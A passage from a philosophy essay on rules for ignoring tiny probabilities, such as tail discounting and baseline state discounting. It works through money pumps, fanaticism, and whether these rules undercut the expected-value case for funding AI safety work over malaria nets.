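Pruss considers a more charitable reading of the proposal, under which one ignores unlikely outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. He objects that this does not settle which outcomes to ignore, since in his game one could start with the lowest prizes or the highest.

Tail discounting supplies an answer. It orders an option's outcomes from worst to best, cuts a probability of t from each end, and takes the average of what remains. An outcome on the edge of a cut loses only part of its probability. If v(s) is the value found at position s along the ordered line, where s runs from 0 at the worst end to 1 at the best, the score is

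score = (1 / (1 − 2t)) × ∫ v(s) ds, from s = t to s = 1 − t.

When two options tie, their expected values without discounting decide between them. With a threshold of 0.03, the rule trims Kosonen's two options as follows:

| Prize | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| $10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| $100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

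After trimming, the two options are identical, so each scores 0.48 × $10 / 0.94, or about $5.11. The tiebreaker is full expected value, which is $6.00 for A and $6.90 for B, so B wins.

Tail discounting always respects statewise dominance. If one option is at least as good as another in every state, its outcome is also at least as good at every position along the line from worst to best. Tail discounting averages the same stretch of the line for both options, so the better option can never get a lower score. If the two tie, the tiebreaker picks the better one. Naive discounting can violate dominance because it can delete different amounts from different options, as when it took 1 per cent from A and 2 per cent from B.

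The individuation problem disappears too, because splitting an outcome into pieces does not change its place in the line. The hourly catastrophes are next to each other at the bad end. With Buffon's threshold, tail discounting removes the worst 1 in 10,000 of all possible outcomes and leaves 99.9 per cent of the 10 per cent risk in the calculation, so the rule does not ignore extinction risk, as *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post on Kosonen's work, reports. If the earliest catastrophes are the worst, the rule removes roughly the first five weeks of the century. In Pruss's game, it drops about 100 numbers from each end and still values the game at half a million dollars.

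The mugger's offer usually falls in the part that the rule cuts off, because a thousand quadrillion happy days would be the best thing that could happen to most people, and its probability is well below t. But someone may already have a fair chance of an outcome that good, for instance if she believes in heaven, as Pascal did, and thinks she may well go there. The offer then falls in the middle of her line of outcomes and counts in full, so tail discounting could require her to pay.

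### The price of trimming

*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a plain-language essay on these rules, says that tail discounting solves the individuation and dominance problems but has one big problem, which is that other people can exploit those who use it. They can be exploited because tail discounting violates Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if X is better than Y, then a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise, for any third option Z and any p above zero. For example, if you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water.

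The theory's other axioms are relatively uncontroversial, according to the forum post *On The Independence Axiom*. Independence makes the value of a gamble linear in its probabilities, so halving the chance of a prize halves the value of that chance. Discounting violates this near the threshold, where halving a chance can reduce its value to zero.

A variation on one of Kosonen's examples shows the conflict. An urn holds 49 white balls and one black one, and you hold a ticket for the next draw. If the ball is white, the ticket pays $1. If it is black, you must toss a coin, winning $1 on heads and losing $1,000,000 on tails. A safer ticket pays $1 on white and nothing on black.

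Let t be 1 per cent. Your ticket has exactly a 1 per cent chance of losing the million, so tail discounting cuts off that loss and scores the ticket at $1. The safer ticket has a 2 per cent chance of paying nothing. Half of that chance survives the trimming, so the safer ticket scores only 99 cents and ranks below the risky one. The tickets differ only if the ball is black. But under tail discounting you should refuse the coin toss by itself, because a 50 per cent chance of losing a million is much too large to trim. Mixing both options with the same 98 per cent chance of $1 has reversed their order, which violates Independence. The reversal occurs however large the loss is, since the risky ticket would still score $1 if the loss were a trillion dollars.

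### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person who makes it, that leaves her poorer than if she had refused them all. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with A, she will swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small sum to get A back. Gustafsson uses such arguments to defend each axiom of expected utility theory. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, uses the argument for Independence, one of these axioms, to argue against discounting.

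In the urn example, a trader approaches you before the draw. He will go away and leave you with your ticket if you pay him half a cent. If you refuse and the ball turns out black, he will offer to cancel the coin toss for free. You know all of this in advance.

You reason backwards. If the ball were black, you would certainly accept the offer to cancel, because nobody wants to risk a million dollars on a coin toss to win one dollar. So refusing to pay amounts to holding the safer ticket, which you value at 99 cents. Paying leaves you with the risky ticket minus half a cent, which you value at 99.5 cents, so you pay. You have now paid to give up a free chance to escape the coin toss, and you hold the ticket you started with but are half a cent poorer whatever happens. You could have kept that ticket for nothing by turning down both offers.

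The same problem arises with more than half a cent at stake and a more realistic threshold than 1 per cent, such as Buffon's 1 in 10,000. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, you face a gamble with a 2 in 10,000 chance of losing a billion dollars and a prize of $1,000 otherwise. The overall chance of the loss is 1 in 10,000, so tail discounting trims it and values the ticket at $1,000. But the gamble on its own is unacceptable, because trimming removes only half of the chance of losing, and the remaining half is an expected loss of about $100,000. The trader can therefore offer to cancel the gamble if the coin lands heads. Because you would accept, the offer lowers the ticket's value to you to $500, and you would pay him $400 to go away.

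Discounters have dealt with some earlier puzzles by judging similar gambles together. A risk too small to count once can then count if someone takes it every day. This does not help here, because the trader needs only one draw or one toss.

Another way out is to pick whatever looks best at the moment, without thinking ahead. Someone who does this would refuse to pay half a cent for a ticket she already has, and would then cancel the coin toss if the ball were black. But the trader can exploit her by giving her the safer ticket first. Before the draw, he sells her the risky one for half a cent, and she accepts because the risky ticket scores higher. If the ball is black, he charges her another half cent to cancel the toss. She ends up with what the safer ticket would have paid, less his fees.

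### Sticking to a plan

A more respectable reply is resolute choice, which means choosing the best plan at the start and following it unless something unexpected happens. Before the draw, the best plan is to keep the risky ticket, refuse to pay the trader and refuse his offer to cancel the toss. A resolute person keeps to this plan and so loses nothing to the trader.

But suppose the ball is black. She must now toss a coin to win a dollar or lose a million, unless she accepts the trader's offer to let her off for free. Her policy requires her to decline. Defenders of resolute choice will say that a good plan sometimes includes steps that one would never take in isolation. Kosonen thinks no plan can justify this one, and it is hard to disagree. The loss could be as large as one likes, and almost certain. If the chance of a black ball were 1.01 per cent and a black ball led to the loss 99 times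 out of 100, the overall chance of losing would still be just under 1 per cent. Yet after drawing a black ball, she would have to accept near-certain ruin for a slight chance of winning a dollar.

Kosonen also has an argument that does not depend on traders or resolute people. Suppose that before the draw you could bind yourself to go through with the coin toss if the ball is black. Under tail discounting, you should bind yourself, because the risky ticket scores higher than the safer one. You would give up the chance to decide after seeing the ball, even though you would lose nothing by waiting.

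A discounter might object that this begs the question. Before the draw, binding yourself to the toss is the same as choosing the risky ticket, and that choice looks bad only to people who already think a 1 per cent chance of disaster matters. This is a fair reply to the claim that binding yourself is irrational, but it doesn't explain why the discounter should change her mind when she sees a black ball. She knew all along that the ball might be black and what would follow. Yet before the draw she wants to go through with the toss if the ball is black, and after seeing a black ball she would do almost anything to avoid it.

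### Refusing the devil's best offer

Beckstead and Thomas use the devil's bargain, in which each swap offers ten times as many years at a slightly lower chance, to show that every theory for valuing gambles must have one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, their near-equivalent of a fanatical one, every swap is worth taking. Under a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C, so every swap can be an improvement even though the last ticket is not better than the first.

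Suppose a large enough prize can always more than make up for a small reduction in the probability of winning it. A series of such swaps then leads from a sure thing to any chance above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the long shot at the end is better than the sure thing at the start, as fanaticism implies. Anyone who rejects fanaticism and keeps transitivity must therefore refuse at least one of the swaps.

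Tail discounting treats a chance p of a prize, with nothing otherwise, as a chance of (p − t) / (1 − 2t), provided that p lies between t and 1 − t. With Buffon's threshold of t = 1 in 10,000, each swap raises the score until the chance of collecting falls below t. A tail discounter therefore accepts 9,205 swaps and refuses the next one, which would make the prize ten times as large but lower its chance from 1.0007 to 0.9997 in 10,000.

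By this point she is almost certain to die that night. Tail discounting stops her before the last 40,000 swaps, but trading a guaranteed year of life for a ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working is still a long shot. Beckstead and Thomas similarly complain that a threshold that rules out some objectionable long shots will always allow others that are barely more likely to succeed. A higher threshold would stop her sooner, but it would also lead her to ignore risks that almost everyone takes seriously.

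They add that refusing such trades is worse than it first seems. Consider a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time. This looks like an excellent offer, since at worst a winning ticket saves one fewer life. A second change raises the large number to 100,000 and lowers the small one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks the original raffle is at least as good as this one must have turned down at least one of these improvements.

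A tail discounter can turn down the first improvement. Suppose her threshold were 9.95 per cent, just below the original raffle's 10 per cent chance of success. In the improved raffle, the 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives lies wholly in the part she ignores, so the only change she counts is that a successful result saves 999 people instead of 1,000. A realistic threshold would lead to the same refusal in a raffle with a much smaller chance of success. Likewise, she would never prefer a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives to a chance of creating one if the first chance were a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold and the second a trillionth of a per cent above it.

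Under tail discounting, events that an agent cannot affect may also change which option she prefers. Suppose the probability p that a distant galaxy contains many happy people is just below her threshold t. She can either create an enormous population here in exactly the cases where that galaxy is inhabited, or create a population the size of the distant one, with a far lower probability q, in cases where the galaxy is empty. If p plus q is above t, tail discounting favours the second option, even though the first offers a much larger population with a much higher probability. The enormous population would exist only in cases she ignores anyway, while the smaller one raises the total chance of a well-populated universe above her threshold.

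### How discounters reply

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* responds to the devil's bargain by adding the swaps together. A person accepts a swap if it changes the probability by less than the smallest amount they care about, treating the change as zero. But they keep a running total of the reductions and count them once the total is noticeable. They stop when the chance of collecting the prize falls below the threshold. This explains how a sensible person could accept many swaps without becoming fanatical. At the last refusal, though, they still turn down a vastly larger prize because its probability is very slightly lower.

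The essay also recommends a smooth discount, which avoids a sudden drop at the threshold by making chances just above it worth almost nothing. Tail discounting already does this, since its formula falls steadily to zero as p approaches t. For a prize of fixed size, this makes the refusal less abrupt. But if the prize can grow without limit, a large enough prize can outweigh any discount above the threshold, while no prize is large enough below it. The essay accepts this as a feature of the view, because someone who thinks sufficiently unlikely prizes are worthless will turn them down. Others suggest that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap. That would explain why nobody can identify the swap at which a sensible person stops, though she must still stop somewhere.

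Beckstead and Thomas do not conclude that we should be fanatics, because recklessness has its own problems. Given any prize, a fanatic can find a second so large that she prefers a 50% chance of it to the first for certain, then a third so large that she prefers a 25% chance of it to the second for certain, and so on. She can then combine the later prizes into one gamble, with a 50% chance of the second, a 25% chance of the third, and so on. As in the St Petersburg game, she prefers this gamble to every prize it could pay, so whatever she won, she would give it up to play again.

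Tail discounting prevents this. With Buffon's threshold, it ignores every prize in that gamble with a chance below 1 in 16,384. The gamble then has a finite value, and some of its prizes are worth more than playing it. Fanatics also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward, while a tail discounter does so only if the chance is above her threshold.

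## What ignoring unlikely outcomes leaves of the case for AI safety

Tail discounting leaves the value of AI safety work almost unchanged, as long as the risk of catastrophe is above the threshold. A model with two outcomes shows why. Either a catastrophe happens, with probability q and a value of 0, or humanity survives and the future has a value of V. On the line from worst to best, catastrophe takes up the first q and survival takes up the rest. The rule cuts t from each end. If q lies between t and 1 − t, the cut at the bad end removes only catastrophe and the cut at the good end removes only survival. That leaves

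score = V × (1 − q − t) / (1 − 2t).

Now suppose that a donation lowers the risk from q to q − d, which is still above t. The top of the fraction grows by d, so the score rises by

gain = dV / (1 − 2t).

Without discounting, the gain would be dV. The divisor is the only trace of the discounting, and it makes the donation slightly more valuable.

Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, the threshold is Buffon's 1 in 10,000, and a $10,000 donation lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which is the cautious estimate. The divisor is then 0.9998, so under tail discounting the donation is worth 1.0002 times its expected value. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, that is 0.80016 of a life instead of 0.8.

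The donor's chance of making a difference is a million times smaller than the threshold, but the rule doesn't discount it at all, because the boundary between catastrophe and survival lies a tenth of the way along the line, far from either cut. The donation moves this boundary by a tiny amount, and the size of the move doesn't affect what gets cut.

### Risks below the threshold

By contrast, if q is below t and nothing worse than the catastrophe can happen, the cut at the bad end removes the catastrophe entirely. The score is then V whether or not anyone lowers the risk further, so further safety work is worth nothing. A tie-breaker could still favor it, but not if it costs even a cent more than doing nothing.

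A government that followed this rule with Buffon's threshold would work to bring a 10 per cent risk down to 1 in 10,000 and then stop. The remaining risk would equal 800,000 expected deaths. If a single safeguard could eliminate a risk of 1.5 in 10,000, the government would count only a third of the reduction, the part above the threshold.

Kosonen gives the name "Low Risks Argument" to the claim that existential catastrophes are improbable enough to ignore. She points out that it needs a time limit, since humanity will almost certainly die out eventually. Even over the next 100 years, most published estimates are far too high for the argument to work. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6, and from engineered pandemics alone at 1 in 30. Only people with much lower estimates, such as the forecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI below one in a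 million, can make the argument.

Even those forecasters may not be able to use it. Tail discounting ranks outcomes by how good they are, regardless of cause, so it groups extinction caused by AI with equally bad extinctions caused by pandemics or nuclear war. The q in the formula is their combined probability. Someone who thinks that AI has a one in a million chance of ending humanity, but that the chance of extinction from any cause is one in 100, should still value a reduction in the AI risk at dV / (1 − 2t).

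Kosonen also argues that tail discounting can keep extinction in the calculation even when its total probability is below t, because the rule cuts only the best and worst outcomes, and extinction may be neither. Suppose extinction has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a future worse than extinction, in which suffering outweighs everything good, has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the rule removes a tenth of the worse future's probability and none of extinction's. In general, the rule keeps an outcome's full probability if worse outcomes and better outcomes each have a total probability of at least t.

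Kosonen thinks that extinction meets both conditions. Humans and animals may already suffer so much that the world is worse than nothing, and it may stay that way, or technology may make life much better. But a real chance of terrible futures is a reason to care less about preventing extinction. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, it makes little difference unless the terrible futures are vastly worse than the good ones are good. If it is 40 per cent, and the terrible futures are as bad as the good ones are good, survival would be worth only a fifth of V.

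### Paying the man in the alley

Kosonen notes in a footnote the objection that a rule that counts extinction even when it is improbable no longer seems to fit the intuition that made discounting small probabilities attractive.

The stranger's offer to turn God's coin saves five people in expectation, and under the formula it is worth 5 / (1 − 2t) people, or about 5.001 with Buffon's threshold. So under this rule, which was devised to stop muggings, you should still hand over your wallet if you would give it up to save five people.

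In a case that Kosonen takes from Balfour, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secretive organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable within two years. The stranger says that a brewery that also develops vaccines needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint of its ale. He adds that Pascal must now spend every waking moment working out which of his actions is least likely to destroy humanity. Pascal hardly believes any of this. But if extinction is already among the outcomes that tail discounting keeps, the rule gives full weight to any slight chance that the pint prevents it.

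Many people discount small probabilities to avoid arranging their lives around remote dangers. A reader who commented on *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. Without a habit of ignoring tiny probabilities, the reader said, they would have put a lot of effort into not moving. Tail discounting would not have given them that habit, because the child's chance of dying from all causes combined was probably too high for death to fall in the tail.

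The rule does stop people from winning every argument by naming a larger prize. Futures in the best t cannot raise V without limit, so once d is small enough, dV is worth less than a pint. If only the eight billion people alive today counted, Evie, the donor with a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction, would save less than a hundred-trillionth of a life in expectation. The man in the alley succeeds because his story makes it common knowledge that an absurdly large number of people depend on the coin. In real life, a discounter can usually treat populations of that size as too unlikely to count.

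So tail discounting limits how much an improbable, very valuable outcome can matter, but it does not discount the small probability that one's own actions make a difference. Sceptics can't use it to dismiss a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe just because that chance is small, though its effect on V might still help their case.

### How much future is left

The far future can make V enormous. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ expected future lives. At that value, a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction is worth 100 trillion lives, far more than any malaria charity could save. But so many people may exist only if humanity settles other planets or creates digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. In the Small Future Argument, Kosonen claims that once we ignore such unlikely possibilities, too few future people remain for the far future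 to dominate our decisions.

Tail discounting can have this effect. If space settlement has a probability below t, it falls in the tail that the rule cuts off. In calculating the value of reducing risk, the rule in effect treats that future as no better than the best one likely enough to keep. A civilisation spread across the galaxy might then count for no more than a long-lived one on Earth.

To see whether enough remains, Kosonen compares two uses of $10,000. Spent on bednets, the money saves about 2.5 lives. A donation to AI safety does as much good through the far future if

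(1 / 10 billion) × future lives = 2.5,

which requires 25 billion expected future lives. She counts only people who live more than 100 years from now, and assumes a steady population of 11 billion with lives of 80 years. It takes 182 years for 25 billion people to live and die at that rate. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, humanity can expect 182 years beyond the next century when its total expected lifespan is 265 years. The other 83 years fall within the century itself.

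An expected lifespan of 265 years corresponds to a risk of about 0.38 per cent a year, or 31 per cent a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is well below 31 per cent, and it covers all existential catastrophes, including some that humanity would survive. The table shows how the comparison changes with the risk.

| Humanity's prospects | Expected years after the next century | Expected future lives | Lives gained from $10,000 for AI safety |
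|---|---|---|---|
| 50% risk of extinction every century | 72 | 9.9 billion | 1.0 |
| 31% every century | 182 | 25 billion | 2.5 |
| 1 in 6 every century | 457 | 63 billion | 6.3 |
| Only natural risks, such as asteroids | 87,000 | 12 trillion | 1,200 |
| As long as a typical hominin species | 1 million | 140 trillion | 14,000 |

None of these figures depends on space settlement or digital minds, and the expected lifespan of 265 years doesn't depend on improbably long survival either. At that level of risk, humanity has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting another 2,000 years, which is five times Buffon's threshold, and those 2,000 years account for 264 of the 265. By contrast, asteroid detection needs an expected lifespan of 600 million years to match bednets, and pandemic prevention needs 900,000 years. Someone who ignores the largest futures could easily reject the case for asteroid detection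 and still accept the one for AI safety.

Kosonen also thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will never settle space or create digital minds, since no known physical law rules out either. If space settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance, that is ten times Buffon's threshold, so the enormous future it would allow can no longer be ignored.

The guess about how much the donation lowers the risk is a greater weakness. If it lowers the risk by 1 in 100 billion instead of 1 in 10 billion, there must be 250 billion future lives at stake for it to match bednets. With a constant risk of 1 in 6 a century, we can expect only a quarter of that number, so bednets do more good. The comparison also treats allowing a future person to exist as equal to saving a child from malaria. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people will reject it, whatever they think about small probabilities.

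Counting present people makes the test easier to pass. The donation saves 0.8 of a life among them, so it needs only 17 billion future lives to make up the difference. Kosonen leaves present people out because she is testing whether the far future matters most, but a donor who only wants to do the most good should count them.

### Does a high risk shrink the prize?

The table also shows that the higher the risk of extinction each century, the fewer future lives there are to protect. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism about extinction therefore weakens the case for preventing it.

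His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r.

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. If someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, r, and leaves later risks as they are, the gain is f × v, where v is the value of one century. This gain doesn't depend on r. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but survival is worth less by the same proportion. Removing all of this century's risk adds one century of human life in expectation, because the next century is just as dangerous.

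If the work instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent, and half a century when it is 2 per cent.

Thorstad considers whether growth would strengthen the pessimist's case for reducing risk. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half the value of the present century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 50 times that value when it is 0.2 per cent. Faster growth makes the future more valuable but widens the gap between how much pessimists and optimists should value reducing risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century also helps less than one might expect. At a risk of 20 per cent, it is worth five-ninths of a century.

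These models are a serious problem for the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, but much less of one for the comparison with bednets. A century of 11 billion people living for 80 years each contains about 14 billion lives, so in the simple model, $10,000 beats bednets if it removes about 1 part in 5.5 billion of this century's extinction risk. If the total risk is 20 per cent, lowering it by 1 in 10 billion removes 1 part in 2 billion, which is more than enough. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) also argues that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates, perhaps far enough to threaten the case for working on it.

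Pessimists can reply that the danger may be temporary. Ord and others think that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which new technology has made it powerful enough to destroy itself before it has learned to control that power. Kosonen suggests that developing artificial general intelligence could be one of a few especially dangerous moments, after which the yearly risk falls sharply. If so, surviving this century would be worth far more than one additional century.

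Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical value, but only if the danger ends soon and the risk then falls very low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty. He compares a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend to one who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

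Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Humanity may grow wiser, but he finds little explanation of how this would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when pessimists mostly fear new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but he sees no reason why an AI that had taken over the Earth could not also defeat a small settlement on Mars.

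Thorstad's most important omission for AI safety is an argument he sets aside in a footnote as too complicated for one paper. A well-controlled AI might end the dangerous period by helping a single authority manage the other risks. If so, solving the AI problem would remove one danger and make the rest less likely, so the future after an averted AI catastrophe could be much safer than the century before it. The argument also requires a great deal of trust in whoever holds that authority.

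The reply holds even if the danger is unlikely to end. In a world with a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, humanity can expect about 14 trillion more lives. A 1 in 100 chance of reaching that world contributes about 140 billion expected lives, more than five times what the AI donation needs to match bednets. A chance of 1 in 550 would be enough to match bednets, and that is well above Buffon's threshold. Thorstad shows that the arguments for a safer future are inconclusive, but does not show that the probability of such a future is below 1 in 550.

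*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, makes a similar point about constant risks. Some economists assume a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at a risk of 0.1 per cent and 10,000 years at 0.01 per cent, so someone who gives the two equal credence should expect it to last 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018 per cent gives the same expected lifespan, and that is much closer to the optimistic figure than to the pessimistic one. The response also quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If he is right, even a future that long is too likely for a discounter to ignore.

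Thorstad allows that some safety work may be worth doing for people alive today, and his argument does not affect that case. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, so that a $10,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 100 million, the donation saves an expected 80 people now alive. That is 32 times as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets.

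## How rules that ignore unlikely impact work

Someone who follows tail discounting pays the man in the alley because that rule depends only on how likely heaven and hell are. To refuse, a sceptic needs a rule that depends on what paying would change, such as difference-making discounting. This rule ignores the possibility that an act changes the outcome when that possibility is too unlikely, even if the outcome itself is likely. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discounts in this way in its example of a researcher whose work lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰. It treats that reduction as zero and favours giving the money to a near-term charity instead.

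### Deleting the states where the act matters

In decision theory, a state is a way the world might be that settles what each available act would lead to. Kosonen (2022), in *How to Discount Small Probabilities*, a chapter of her thesis, describes a rule called baseline state discounting. It compares an act with doing nothing and groups together the states in which the comparison comes out the same way. It then deletes every group with a probability below t and averages what the act gains in the rest. If v(a, s) is the value of act a in state s, and v(0, s) is the value of doing nothing there, the score is

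score = Σ p(s) × [v(a, s) − v(0, s)] / Σ p(s),

where both sums run over the groups that remain. Ordinary expected value breaks ties.

Kosonen applies the rule to the donor with $10,000, using the cautious figures of a 0.1 per cent risk and a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting it:

| | Catastrophe whatever she does | Catastrophe only if she does nothing | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
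| Probability | About 0.001 | 1 in 10 billion | About 0.999 |
| She donates to AI safety | Catastrophe | Safe | Safe |
| She does nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Safe |

Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's both delete the middle column. In the other two columns, donating and doing nothing have the same result, so the donation scores zero. The tiebreaker ranks donating above doing nothing only if donating costs her nothing. Kosonen assumes for simplicity that spending the $10,000 on malaria nets instead would save two lives for certain. Neither threshold deletes a certain outcome, so the nets score two lives and rank above the donation. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, calls this objection to working on existential risk the No Difference Argument.

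The rule has to average an act's gains relative to doing nothing. Kosonen's own definition instead averages the total value of the outcomes, and she notes that the donation might then come out marginally better than doing nothing. This margin can be enormous. Deleting the middle column and scaling up the other two raises the chance of a safe world by 0.999 in 10 billion, nearly as much as the donation really raises it. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, that increase is worth about 100 trillion lives, so the donation beats the nets. Averaging gains avoids this because the gain is zero in both remaining columns.

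### The coin under both kinds of rule

An act can avert a catastrophe only in states where one was coming. Its chance of doing so is therefore

p+ = q × e,

where e is the chance that the act averts the catastrophe, given that one is coming. Since e is at most 1, p+ can never exceed q. If the catastrophe is too unlikely to count, so is the chance of averting it. But a likely catastrophe can go with a negligible p+. With a baseline risk of 10 per cent and Buffon's threshold, p+ counts only if e is at least 1 in 1,000. With a risk of 2 per cent, e must be at least 1 in 200.

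The baseline risk does not limit the harm an act can do in the same way, because p- can be as high as 1 − q. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in a million might still have a 1 in 100 chance of causing one by building something reckless. Both kinds of rule would count that 1 in 100 chance.

In the alley, q is a half and e is 1 in N, so p+ is 1 in 2N. Baseline state discounting sorts the possibilities like this:

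| | Tails, and he can't turn the coin | Tails, and he can | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Almost 1/2 | 1 in 2N | 1/2 |
| You pay | Hell, no wallet | Heaven, no wallet | Heaven, no wallet |
| You refuse | Hell | Hell | Heaven |

The rule deletes the middle column, and in the other two you lose your wallet for nothing, so you should refuse. The stranger can't change this by naming a larger population, because the rule deletes the column regardless of how much is at stake there.

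Under this rule, Pascal should also refuse the mugger when he already thinks he may go to heaven, a case in which tail discounting could require him to pay. The rule depends on the chance that paying brings him happiness he would not otherwise have had, and that chance is still tiny.

The next table applies Buffon's threshold to several cases. Its last row assumes that every other likely outcome is less bad than the catastrophe.

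| Case | q | p+ | Tail discounting | Baseline state discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger and the coin | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2N | Counts | Ignores |
| $10,000 for AI safety, cautious estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | Counts | Ignores |
| A company's safeguard (invented) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts |
| Preventing a one in a million catastrophe | 1 in a million | At most 1 in a million | Ignores | Ignores |

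### Comparing the options with each other

A rule could compare the available options directly instead of comparing each with doing nothing. Pairwise state discounting takes them two at a time. Set-dependent state discounting takes all of them at once. Kosonen tests both on a donor who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent and, unrealistically, ignores anything below 2 per cent. The donor has three options:

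- Malaria nets save two lives and leave the risk at 5 per cent.
- A pure AI safety programme lowers the risk to 3 per cent.
- A mixed programme lowers the risk to 4 per cent and saves one life.

Under the pairwise rule, the pure programme beats the nets because it averts the catastrophe in 2 per cent of cases, which is just enough to count. The nets beat the mixed programme because they save two lives rather than one, and the mixed programme's 1 per cent chance of averting the catastrophe is too small to count. But the mixed programme beats the pure one, because it saves a life and the two differ over the catastrophe in only 1 per cent of cases. Every option loses to another, so the rule doesn't identify a best option, and it leaves the donor open to a money pump.

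The set-dependent rule avoids the circle by using one division of the states for all three options. In 1 per cent of cases both AI programmes avert the catastrophe, and in another 1 per cent only the pure one does. Neither group is likely enough to count, so the rule ranks the malaria nets first. But if the mixed programme is withdrawn, the two groups merge into a single 2 per cent chance, which is likely enough to count, and the rule ranks the pure programme first. A donor who was about to choose AI safety would switch to malaria nets after hearing about a second AI safety programme, even though she would never fund that programme.

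Baseline state discounting avoids both problems here because it gives each option a single score. The pure programme ranks first because its 2 per cent counts, followed by the nets with a score of two lives and the mixed programme with a score of one.

The pairwise and set-dependent rules also violate stochastic dominance, the principle that an act is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Kosonen shows this with the two options used earlier against lexical discounting. A has a 50 per cent chance of $10 and a 1 per cent chance of $100. B has a 49 per cent chance of $10 and a 2 per cent chance of $100. Each option depends on its own coin, which pays $10 for heads, nothing for tails and $100 if it lands on its edge. With a threshold of 3 per cent, both rules ignore every state in which either coin lands on its edge.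 In the remaining states, A's coin is slightly more likely to land heads, so both rules rank A higher, with an expected value of $5.05 against $5.00 for B. But B stochastically dominates A, because it gives the same 51 per cent chance of at least $10 and twice the chance of $100.

When the two options depended on the same draw, both rules would have selected B, because A and B differed in only one unlikely state, which left the choice to the tiebreaker. So to apply these rules, one has to know whether the prizes depend on the same events, as well as the chance of each prize.

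### Dividing up the states

All of these rules depend on how one groups the states. A company's safeguard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe easily passes Buffon's threshold. But if the catastrophe is equally likely in any hour of the century, the safeguard's chance of averting one in a particular hour is about 1 in 877 million. Someone who treats each hour as a separate state would therefore ignore the safeguard. Kosonen calls this the state individuation problem. Naive discounting has a parallel problem with outcomes.

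As with outcomes, separating states only when their results differ in value doesn't help much, because catastrophes at different hours differ slightly in value. The rule could still ignore an act that would almost certainly save the world, if the act might do so at many different times.

The three columns in the donor's table come from grouping states by whether an AI catastrophe happens, regardless of when or how, which Kosonen considers arbitrary. For example, a law might have a 0.8 in 10,000 chance of averting a pandemic that someone designs with AI, and a 0.7 in 10,000 chance of averting an AI takeover. Buffon would ignore both chances if he considered them separately. If he classed both events as AI catastrophes, the law would have a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of averting one, and he would not ignore it.

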